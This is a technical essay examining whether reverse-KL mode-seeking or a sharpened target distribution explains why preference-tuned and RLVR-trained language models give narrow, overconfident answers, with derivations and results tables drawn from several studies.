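Forward KL puts probability between separate peaks. For the earlier target with equal peaks at −3 and 3, the forward-KL Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 10. Its density is highest midway between the peaks, and about 25% of its probability lies within one unit of that midpoint, compared with about 2% of the target's. If the peaks stood for two camps in a moral dispute, this approximation would have the right average and spread but would predict many more moderates than there are.

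EP may also fail to converge. So and Turner (2024), in *Fearless Stochasticity in Expectation Propagation*, describe standard EP as a shortened version of a nested procedure. The full procedure runs its inner updates to convergence before each outer step, and is guaranteed to converge. Standard EP loses that guarantee because it takes only one inner step each time. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues say the full procedure is often too slow to be useful. Taking smaller steps can help standard EP converge, but *Message passing with relaxed moment matching* (2012) points out that this doesn't guarantee convergence and can make difficult cases very slow.

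Minka says that when the approximating family fits the target poorly, EP-style methods with a forward-type divergence probably "won't converge at all", and he recommends a reverse-type divergence as the safer choice. A poor fit is also where the choice of divergence matters most, so switching to EP to cure overconfidence may fail in the cases where it would make the most difference. EP can also give inaccurate answers. When Cunningham and colleagues used it to calculate the probability that a Gaussian variable falls inside a region, the answers were highly accurate for rectangular regions, but some were "almost arbitrarily wrong" for general polyhedra.

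Random sampling causes further trouble because EP converts the moments of the tilted distribution into other parameters, such as precisions, and the conversion isn't linear. Suppose the true variance is 1 and a noisy estimate is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The estimate is right on average, but the resulting precision is 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33 instead of 1. Errors like this can accumulate across updates and make EP unstable. Two variants by So and Turner remain stable even with a single random draw per update, so this weakness may be fixable.

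Alpha-divergences estimated from draws of q have a related problem, because the estimate averages powers of the ratio p/q and a few rare draws with huge ratios can dominate it. This gets worse as α approaches 1 and as the number of unknowns grows. Even with 10,000 draws at every step, Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul ran the intermediate divergences only on targets with few unknowns, where the optimisation was stable. For forward KL, they took the variances from long MCMC runs.

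Sampling was less of a problem for black-box alpha. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues measured the bias in its gradient, which is how far the average gradient was from the correct one, on a data set of Boston house prices. With one draw, the bias was 0.28 at α = 1 and 0.05 near α = 0. With ten draws, it fell to 0.008 and 0.0001 respectively, while the random variation in the gradient was about 12.

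### Which alpha predicts best

Minka tested alpha-divergences on a simple forecasting task. He generated 210 random mixtures of two Gaussians, fitted a single Gaussian to each at several values of α, and compared the probabilities that the mixture and the fitted Gaussian gave to values above zero. The average error was lowest at α = 1. Reverse-type divergences did worse because they tended to give extreme forecasts, with nearly all the probability on one side of zero. The argument about language models predicts this pattern, though here it comes from fitting one Gaussian to a mixture of two.

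In all their black-box alpha experiments, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues used real data and mean-field Gaussians. On four classification data sets with a simple probit model, all the settings of α performed about equally well overall, with α = 1 slightly ahead. On a range of regression problems with small neural networks, no setting was best on every problem, but α = 0.5 was good overall.

Two larger experiments gave opposite results. In the first, a network learned from 50,000 examples to predict how efficiently molecules would convert sunlight into electricity. In the second, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image collection. The log-likelihood in the table is the average log of the probability density that the network gave to the true efficiency. Higher is better, and both false confidence and needless doubt lower it.

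| α | Molecules: prediction error | Molecules: log-likelihood | Digits: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | −0.93 | 1.51% |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | −0.74 | 1.44% |
| 0 (variational Bayes) | 1.14 | −1.38 | 1.36% |
| −1 | not tried | not tried | 1.33% |

On the molecules, α = 1 gave larger errors than variational Bayes but a much better log-likelihood. Its uncertainty must therefore have matched its errors better, which fits the view that reverse KL leaves too little variance. The best setting on both measures was α = 0.5. On the digits, performance improved steadily as α fell, and the best setting was −1, which is more strongly mode-seeking than reverse KL. Log-likelihood ranked the settings in the same order as error rate, so wider distributions over the parameters made the network's probabilities worse as well as its guesses. As with cold posteriors, a narrower distribution sometimes gives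 better predictions.

For premise 1, this means the choice of divergence matters when the approximating family doesn't contain the target, but no choice gets every kind of uncertainty right. When the family does contain the target, every alpha-divergence, like reverse KL, is lowest at the target, so changing α can't correct an answer that is too narrow. The error must then come from the optimisation or the target.

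## The distribution that preference tuning aims for

Premise 2, that preference tuning minimises a reverse KL, is provably true whenever the KL penalty is on. But the target distribution is often much narrower than the range of opinion among the annotators, so a model can become narrow just by matching its target.

### From a penalised reward to a reverse KL

The KL penalty in the tuning objective is an average over the model's answers, just like the score, so for a single prompt both terms fit inside one average:

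$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(y) - \beta\ln\pi(y) + \beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\bigr]$$

Taking −β outside the average and writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Bigl[\ln\pi(y) - \ln\bigl(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The product inside the second logarithm isn't a probability distribution yet, because its values don't add up to one. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, Z, gives the target distribution:

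$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta\ln Z$$

Z doesn't depend on π, so the model that maximises the objective also minimises the reverse KL to the target, as Korbak and colleagues showed. The penalty is a different KL, which compares the model with the reference model rather than the target.

For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, beta is 1, and the first answer scores ln 4, or 1.386, while the second scores 0. The target is then 80/20. A model that matches it has an average score of 1.109 and a penalty of 0.193, so its objective is 0.916. A model that gives the first answer 99% of the time has a higher average score, 1.372, but its penalty is 0.637, so its objective is only 0.735. The difference of 0.181 equals the reverse KL from 99/1 to 80/20. The objective therefore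 penalises overshooting the target, and a flexible model trained to the optimum would stop at 80/20.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the gradients also match, so each step that raises the tuning objective also lowers the reverse KL. DPO takes different steps because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but it has the same optimum.

### A posterior over texts

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as a Bayesian posterior, using a framework that Levine reviews in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). They introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether a text is "optimal" and set the probability of yes to exp(r), with the rewards shifted so that none is above zero. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each text given that it is optimal. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the reference model's distribution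 over texts given that they are inoffensive.

This posterior is a distribution over texts, not over moral views, possible reward functions or the model's parameters. Suppose a reward model scores an essay in favour of assisted dying 0.5 higher than an essay against it. If the reference model assigns the essays equal probability and beta is 0.1, a model matching the target would write the essay in favour 99.3% of the times it writes one of the two. That percentage would be the same whether the reward model had learned the 0.5 gap from a hundred comparisons or a hundred thousand.

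Critics have objected to the same omission elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) shows that the framework ignores epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty that more data would reduce) and that algorithms derived from it can do badly even on simple tasks. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) adds that treating the exponentiated reward as evidence can produce "arbitrarily poor" posteriors. Both papers are about agents that have to explore an unfamiliar environment, which is a different problem from tuning a chatbot, but the tuning target also treats the reward as known. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which includes the Bayesian argument, explicitly takes the preferences as given and defines them as those of the system's designers.

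In this reading, a beta of 0.1 makes the evidence term exp(r) to the tenth power, which is what Bayes' rule would give after ten independent observations of the same evidence. The result resembles a cold posterior, except that the prior keeps its original strength. Developers choose beta based on how well the tuned model performs, so the certainty of this "posterior" is largely a design decision.

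Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Either step can produce a narrow model. The mode-seeking argument is about the approximation, and it assumes that the target is broad enough for the model to end up narrower.

### How many peaks the target has

GX-Chen and colleagues repeat the two-peak comparison with a distribution in which the probability of every outcome can be adjusted separately. Minimizing either KL then recovers both peaks. They count large neural networks as flexible in this sense, though a real model may still not reach its target distribution.

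For a model that does reach it, the number of peaks depends on the target alone. Z cancels when we compare two answers, which leaves a simple formula:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their relative probability in the target distribution depends only on the reward gap and beta. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with a reward gap of 0.1 and a beta of 0.001, which they describe as a common value for beta. The better answer is then e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, or more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times. Even a model that matched this target perfectly would, in practice, never give the second answer.

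When the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and beta has no effect. This is the usual situation in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is still 15 times as likely under the target, so any imbalance between correct answers comes from the reference model.

If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, beta decides which answer is more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model. An unfamiliar answer has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives these odds:

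| Beta | Odds under the target |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 for the familiar answer |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 for the familiar answer |
| 0.132 | even |
| 0.1 | 1.8 to 1 for the unfamiliar answer |
| 0.01 | 11 billion to 1 for the unfamiliar answer |

A large beta keeps probability on two good answers, but it also leaves more probability on answers that score badly. When beta falls from 0.1 to 0.01, one of the good answers loses nearly all its probability, even though the direction of the KL divergence is the same.

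Some RLVR recipes have no penalty, so this target doesn't exist for them. Any mixture of correct answers earns the maximum average reward, whether the model spreads its answers evenly or always gives the same one. How much variety survives therefore depends on the details of training.

### Why a forward-KL penalty isn't forward-KL training

Because reverse KL has a reputation for mode-seeking, several groups have replaced the penalty KL(π||π_ref) with KL(π_ref||π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this doesn't turn tuning into forward-KL minimisation. The change reverses only the comparison with the reference model, and the reward is still averaged over the model's own answers. They prove that the new objective's gradient doesn't match that of a forward KL to any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward.

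The optimum does change. If the highest-scoring answers have some probability under the reference model, it is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. For two equally familiar answers with a reward gap of 0.1 and a beta of 0.001, this formula gives 99.5% and 0.5%. That is far less extreme than the 10⁴³ to 1 under the reverse-KL penalty, but someone who asked the question a hundred times would still be more likely than not to see only one answer. With beta at 0.1 the two penalties hardly differ: the better answer gets 71% under the forward penalty and 73% under the reverse one.

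Genuine forward-KL training towards the original target would be supervised fine-tuning on samples from it. Those are hard to get, because the target is the distribution that training is meant to produce. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that methods such as STaR and RAFT, which generate answers, keep the high-scoring ones and fine-tune on them, approximate forward-KL training. Even if such a method worked perfectly, it would give the same result as reverse KL for a flexible model, which is still a ratio of 10⁴³ to 1 in the 0.1-gap example.

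### Changing the reward to keep several answers

If the target is the problem, a different reward can fix it. GX-Chen and colleagues set a reward threshold for good answers and choose as an anchor, z, the good answer that is most likely under the reference model. Every good answer y then gets the reward r(z) + β(ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)), while answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. This makes all good answers equally likely under the target. The change in reward can be small. With β at 0.001, an answer 15 times less likely than the anchor gets a reward only 0.0027 higher than the anchor's.

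In their simplest test, they prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Over a range of betas, all but one of the ordinary training runs produced a model that always gave only one of the numbers. With the adjusted reward, many runs produced models that learned the format and gave the two numbers about equally often. This worked with either direction of the penalty.

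The ordinary runs are hard to explain if collapse comes only from matching the target. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the target should have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Most runs collapsed onto 1, which the starting model favoured, but not all did. A run that always answers 2 gives only the answer that was less likely under its target, so something in the training itself must have removed the variety in that run.

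The results on open-ended questions were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts and counted how many of ten answers to a question were meaningfully different. The untuned model averaged 4.0, and a standard reinforcement learning method reduced this to 3.9. The adjusted reward raised it to 4.1 with the reverse penalty and 4.6 with the forward one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the reverse-penalty gain could easily be due to chance. All the trained models gave less varied answers than the untuned one when variety was measured by the average distance between the answers' embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning). In a drug-design task, training with the adjusted reward produced 6,834 different high-scoring molecules within a fixed budget, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, with about the same structural variety.

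### Preferences raised to a power

The formulas so far take the rewards as given. In RLHF they come from a reward model fitted to people's choices, which lets us compare the target with the original split of opinion. Slocum and colleagues do this for the standard reward model. It is trained so that, if a share p of raters prefers the first of two answers, the scores satisfy

$$\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = p$$

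The odds among the raters, p/(1 − p), are therefore equal to exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The target divides this reward gap by beta, which raises the odds to the power 1/β:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

With a reference model that finds both answers equally likely, the majority answer gets the following probabilities:

| Beta | 80/20 split | 55/45 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% |
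| 0.5 | 94% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 88% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 99.9999998% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1. At those values, a slight preference among the raters can make the model almost certain to give the favored answer. The target distribution reproduces the raters' split only when beta is 1.

The result also holds for more than two answers, provided that a single score per answer can explain all the raters' choices. In the survey on income inequality, a beta of 0.2 is enough to raise the minimum wage answer from 55% to 99.2% under the target distribution. The model in that example, with its 99%, could therefore be matching its training target, without the approximation having lost a peak.

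The reference model can distort the split further. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this happens even with a perfect reward model and a beta of 1. If people prefer the second of two answers by 60 to 40, but the reference model gives the first a probability of 99%, the target still gives the first 98.5%. Replacing the KL penalty with other divergences from the same broad family doesn't remove the effect.

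Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided reference models are by sampling pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One answer in a pair was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If so, much of this "prior" reflects wording and length, which have little to do with whether an answer is right. They call the result a bias, but on the Bayesian reading, multiplying the reference odds by the preference odds is Bayes' rule. It is a bias only if the model is supposed to reproduce the raters' preferences.

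### Restoring the spread with the same KL

The KL penalty does two jobs. As Korbak notes in the thesis, it rewards texts that the reference model finds likely, which keeps the model fluent, and texts that the current model finds unlikely, which keeps it varied. Beta controls both. Slocum and colleagues give each job its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps beta for closeness to the reference model and uses a new weight, α (unrelated to the alpha of alpha-divergences), for entropy:

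$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)], \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

When α equals β, the method is ordinary RLHF or DPO. Raising α flattens the target distribution, but training still minimises the reverse KL divergence to it.

They took a version of Mistral-7B that already had supervised fine-tuning and trained it further on a large set of preference comparisons. They then tested its calibration on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. DPO made the model clearly worse calibrated on both. Raising the entropy weight reversed this, and a high enough weight made the models better calibrated than the starting model. Accuracy stayed about the same, and was slightly higher than DPO's when α was just above β.

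This is good evidence that a model tuned with reverse KL doesn't have to be badly calibrated. It is weaker evidence about why DPO harmed calibration, because a flatter target would help any overconfident model, including one that had become narrower than its target. Also, the theory is about how many people prefer an answer, while these tests measured how often an answer was correct.

Raising α has limits as a fix. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 only lowers the majority answer's target probability from 99.9999% to 99.9%. Reproducing an 80/20 split takes an α of 1, ten times a typical beta of 0.1. The reference probabilities are then raised to the power 0.1, so a sentence that was a million times as likely as a string of nonsense becomes only four times as likely. This may be one reason why Slocum and colleagues found that quality eventually fell as they raised α.

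Xiao and colleagues met the same problem when they removed the reference model and kept only an entropy term with a weight of 1. In theory, this target matches the reward model's preferences exactly, but OPT-1.3B produced text that didn't read like human writing. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Applying the entropy term only to answers with a reasonably high probability under the reference model restored fluency and reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama-2-7B.

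### When sharpening is justified

Slocum and colleagues accept that some sharpening is useful. For some experiments, they used helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons on which raters disagree 37% of the time, and they think much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, a target that favours the majority answer removes noise, as a majority vote would.

We can work out how much sharpening this justifies. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each rater independently picks it 55% of the time. Each vote for an answer then multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 55/45, and opposing votes cancel. If 100 raters split 55 to 45, the majority answer leads by ten votes, so its odds are (55/45)¹⁰, a probability of 88%. Preference tuning with a beta of 0.1 aims for exactly this probability when raters split 55/45. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a ten-vote lead justifies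 a probability of 99.9999%, and 16 raters can produce that lead by splitting 13 to 3.

So if the disagreement is error, the sharpened target can have the right level of confidence, and a model that reproduced the 80/20 split would give the worse answer a fifth of the time. The experiments also show some benefit from sharpening. On medium-difficulty school mathematics problems, the DPO model solved 9.0% on the first attempt, and the model with 10% more entropy weight solved 5.8%. But on the hardest problems, with 128 attempts each, the DPO model solved 49% and the more varied model solved 58%.

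The calculation fails if the raters disagree because they have different values. A larger panel would measure the size of the minority more precisely but wouldn't make it smaller, and a ten-vote lead would be little evidence of which side was right. Beta sets the same exponent in both cases, so a beta that suits careless errors in arithmetic will make the target far too one-sided on assisted dying, if the aim is to represent what people think.

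### Two explanations of the same narrowness

The sharpened target is a rival explanation to mode-seeking because the two have different remedies. If the target has several peaks and the model has lost some, a more flexible model or a better optimiser should recover them. But if the target has only one peak, better training will remove whatever variety is left. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping training early therefore reduces the distortion, but can't eliminate it while the target itself is distorted.

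The log-ratio formula offers a direct test of whether mode-seeking made a model one-sided. Anyone with access to the reference model, the reward model and the tuned model can measure how far tuning moved the log-odds between two answers and compare that with the shift the formula gives. With an 80/20 preference and a beta of 0.1, the target shift is 13.9. If the actual shift is 5, two answers that started at even odds end up at about 150 to 1. The model is then very one-sided, but less so than its target, so mode-seeking can't be the reason.

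Researchers still disagree about which explanation fits RLVR. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that RLVR often makes models more accurate on the first attempt but less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and they partly blame the mode-seeking reverse KL for this decline. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead blames maximising average reward, and treats weak regularisation as an incomplete explanation.

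When correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the target distribution always gives correct answers at least as much total probability as the reference model did. A model that matched the target would therefore do at least as well as the reference model with any number of attempts. If a tuned model does worse on the training problems when given many attempts, it hasn't matched the target.

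## Training that misses its target, and tests with other divergences

A tuned model can miss its target distribution because no setting of its parameters reproduces the target, which is called misspecification, or because training never reaches a setting that does. Under misspecification, the textbook mechanism would apply again, in which a restricted approximation comes out too narrow. A failure of training can also leave a model too narrow, but the divergence isn't necessarily the cause. Both problems occur in a toy example small enough to compute exactly.

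### A model that can't represent its target

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) trains a model to write texts of three tokens, each of them 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 possible texts, a checker accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match, such as 010 and 222. The starting model has slightly uneven random probabilities and passes the check about 35% of the time. The ideal result of training is the filtered model, which is the starting model with the rejected texts removed and the relative probabilities of the nine valid texts unchanged. Its entropy is about 2.0, close to the maximum of 2.2 for nine texts.

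With a KL penalty, the target distribution approaches the filtered model as beta falls. Under the target formula, valid texts have 98.8% of the probability at a beta of 0.2 and 99.99% at 0.1, so lowering beta further hardly changes the target.

Dymetman trains a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. When it chooses the last token, it has no information about the first, so it can't represent the filtered model. Training uses exact gradients over all 27 texts, which rules out sampling noise as a cause of any collapse. Entropy starts near 3.1 and falls with beta:

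| Beta | Entropy | Most likely texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The forward KL from the filtered model is about 6.3 for the collapsed bigram model and about 1.0 for the best bigram model on that measure. Since the bigram family includes models much closer to the filtered model, Dymetman concludes that the reverse-KL objective causes the collapse.

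However, the bigram model with the lowest forward KL passes the check only 39% of the time, barely more than the starting model, so a developer who wanted valid texts would have little use for it.

A bigram model that produces only valid texts can produce at most three of the nine. It chooses the last token from the middle token alone, so the first and last tokens always match only if each middle token always appears with the same token on both sides. That leaves one text per middle token, so the entropy is at most ln 3, or 1.10. Requiring a bigram model to produce only valid texts therefore lowers its entropy from 2.0 to 1.1 or less, regardless of the divergence.

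### From three texts to one

The further fall from 1.1 to 0.04 has another cause. A model that writes 000, 111 and 222 in the starting model's proportions always passes, as does one that writes only 000. The first stays closer to the starting model, so it has a smaller penalty and scores higher at every beta.

Dymetman's figures imply that the three texts together have about 51% of the filtered model's probability, and 000 alone has about 33%. At a small beta, the reverse KL to the target is therefore about −ln 0.51, or 0.67, for the three-text model and −ln 0.33, or 1.1, for the one-text model. The broader model has the lower reverse KL, but training failed to find it.

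The tuning objective favors the broader model only slightly, by beta times the difference in KL, or 0.004 at a beta of 0.01. Gains in accuracy count in full, so they dominate the early steps of training. By the time the model nearly always passes, it is already close to writing a single text, and the objective does little to broaden it again.

Dymetman also tried a model that had no bigram restriction and could represent the target exactly. It collapsed too when beta was small and training began from the starting model. A warm start, which begins training from the solution for a moderate beta, greatly reduced the collapse. The outcome therefore depended on the path training took, as it did for the bell-curve mixtures of Soletskyi and colleagues.

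Large language models are far more flexible than a bigram model, but writing from left to right still restricts them. To match the filtered model, a language model has to weigh each possible next token by the chance that the finished answer will pass the check. For a difficult proof, estimating that chance may be as hard as finding the proof. A model that repeats one memorised answer doesn't need to estimate it. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that, for some simple checkers, no model of this type can match the filtered distribution. These proofs establish that misspecification is possible, but they don't establish how large the gap is for the checkers developers use.

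### Winner-take-all without a penalty

RLVR without a KL penalty has no target distribution for the model to approximate, so it isn't variational inference. Theorems about reverse KL therefore can't explain why it narrows the model's answers.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to a feedback loop. The model learns from its own samples, so a correct answer that is already common gets more reinforcement, which makes it more common still. They show in an idealised model that this way of learning produces the concentration, and that the all-or-nothing reward doesn't itself favour it.

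A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. It has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities as a language model does. Gradient ascent on the average reward raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the first answer's score initially rises three times as fast as the second's. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, it gives the first answer 95% of the time and the second 4%. The odds between them have risen from 3:1 to about 24:1, whereas the filtered model would have kept them at 3:1.

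This calculation uses exact averages. Real training uses a handful of samples, which makes things worse for rare answers. An answer with a 1% probability has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 samples, and training can't reinforce an answer the model doesn't produce. The same feedback may explain the runs in which GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for 1 and 2, and the model ended up producing only one of them.

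To measure the effect, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that neighbouring points differ. Its checker identifies which solution a model has found, so two wordings of the same solution count as one. Their main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ. In Qwen2.5-3B, RLVR lowered this chance in 14 of 15 combinations of task and training algorithm. On Python problems, the number the model could solve in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

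Much larger models also vary little in their answers to these problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. This result doesn't show which stage of training caused the repetition. The repetition also isn't overconfidence, because high confidence is justified when every answer is right.

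D'Aliberti and colleagues propose storing one example of each distinct solution the model finds and continuing to train on all the stored examples equally. This breaks the feedback loop because a solution stays in training even after the model stops producing it. The method raised both accuracy and variety at all three model sizes they tried. Training on stored examples is ordinary supervised learning, so it amounts to minimising a forward KL from an even mixture of the stored solutions.

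### Other penalties in preference tuning

Researchers have also tried changing the divergence directly. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) made an early attempt with f-DPO, which replaces the reverse-KL penalty behind DPO with other divergences. One option is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. As with RLHF, using a forward-KL penalty doesn't turn f-DPO into forward-KL training.

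Wang and colleagues tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured how accurately it picked the preferred answer and how varied its own answers were. As before, alpha runs from reverse KL at 0 to forward KL at 1.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 |
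| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 |

Reverse KL gave the least varied answers and forward KL the most varied, as the mode-seeking account predicts. But the model with the forward-KL penalty had learned very little about people's preferences, since its accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give. Its answers may have been more varied mainly because tuning had changed it less. Raising beta with the usual reverse-KL penalty would also make tuning change the model less.

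Wang and colleagues also proved a result about calibration. For two models, 1 and 2, the difference in expected calibration error satisfies

$$\mathrm{ECE}_1 - \mathrm{ECE}_2 \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_2)}\right]$$

where the average is over prompts x. If the reference model is well calibrated and tuning barely moves it, the tuned model must be well calibrated too. Similar bounds hold for the other divergences, so the theorem doesn't favour any one of them.

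The bound is also very loose. An ECE can't exceed 1, so the KL bound gives no information once the KL reaches 0.125 on every prompt. Moving from a 50/50 split between two answers to 80/20 takes a KL of 0.193, for which the bound is 1.24. The theorem is therefore probably uninformative for tuning that noticeably changes a model's answers.

Wang and colleagues tested calibration by using the tuned model to predict which of two answers people had preferred. The calibration error grew during training, but it grew less with a larger beta. A stronger penalty therefore helped preserve calibration, at least for predicting annotators' choices.

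### Aiming at the filtered model

A more direct test is to train a model towards the filtered distribution and vary only the divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) do this in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, with a method called α-DPG. They can't use reverse KL for this target, because the filtered model gives wrong answers zero probability, which makes the reverse KL infinite for any model that has any chance of making a mistake. But they can use divergences close to reverse KL, and they prove that these depend almost entirely on how often the model is right, and hardly at all on how it spreads its probability over the correct answers.

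Kruszewski and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, with up to 256 attempts at each. The standard method they compared against was GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The last column of the table measures the variety of the lemmas, or earlier results, that the proofs relied on. Their alpha scale runs in the opposite direction from the one used here, so their values have been converted.

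| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts | Entropy of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.001 (almost reverse KL) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.1 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
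| α-DPG, α = 1 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |

Training with α = 0.75 instead of a value close to reverse KL let the model solve 14 more of the 200 problems in 256 attempts, but made it less reliable on the first attempt. Kruszewski and colleagues interpret this as support for the view that mode-seeking reverse KL causes the loss of variety in RLVR.

The GRPO results complicate that reading. The run that lost variety had no KL penalty, while the run with a strong reverse-KL penalty solved only three fewer problems than the best setting of alpha. On this evidence, a developer who wants to keep variety could get most of the benefit by restoring the usual reverse-KL penalty.

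The penalised run also finished far from its target. At face value, a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct proof by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even on a problem that the starting model solves 1% of the time, more than 99% of proofs drawn from the target distribution would be correct. The trained model was right on 60.7% of first attempts. It kept its variety because it was still close to the starting model after 200 training steps, so we can't treat its answers as those of the best reverse-KL fit.

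Changing the divergence can change both the best distribution within a restricted family and the path that training takes, and Kruszewski and colleagues say that their results don't separate the two. They suggest starting near forward KL and moving gradually towards reverse KL. If the final model kept more variety than one trained near reverse KL throughout, the path would explain at least part of the difference. Dymetman's warm starts are a small-scale version of this test, in which the path mattered a great deal.

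### Penalties that rehearse old answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case against reverse KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. They used Bird, a collection of questions about databases, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. They then tested the model on Bird, on a second collection called Spider, and on mathematics, which was not part of this training.

Unlike the usual penalty, the alternative penalties apply only to questions the starting model already answers reliably. Before training, the model attempts every question eight times. Questions it solves at least six times go into a "near-perfect" set, where the penalty keeps the model close to its old correct answers. The table gives the percentage of questions solved. The mathematics column averages six test sets, with between 8 and 64 attempts per question.

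| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward-KL penalty | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon penalty | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward and reverse KL penalties gave almost the same results on the task the model was trained for, but only the forward penalty fully preserved its mathematical ability. With the reverse penalty, the model lost more of that ability than it did with no penalty.

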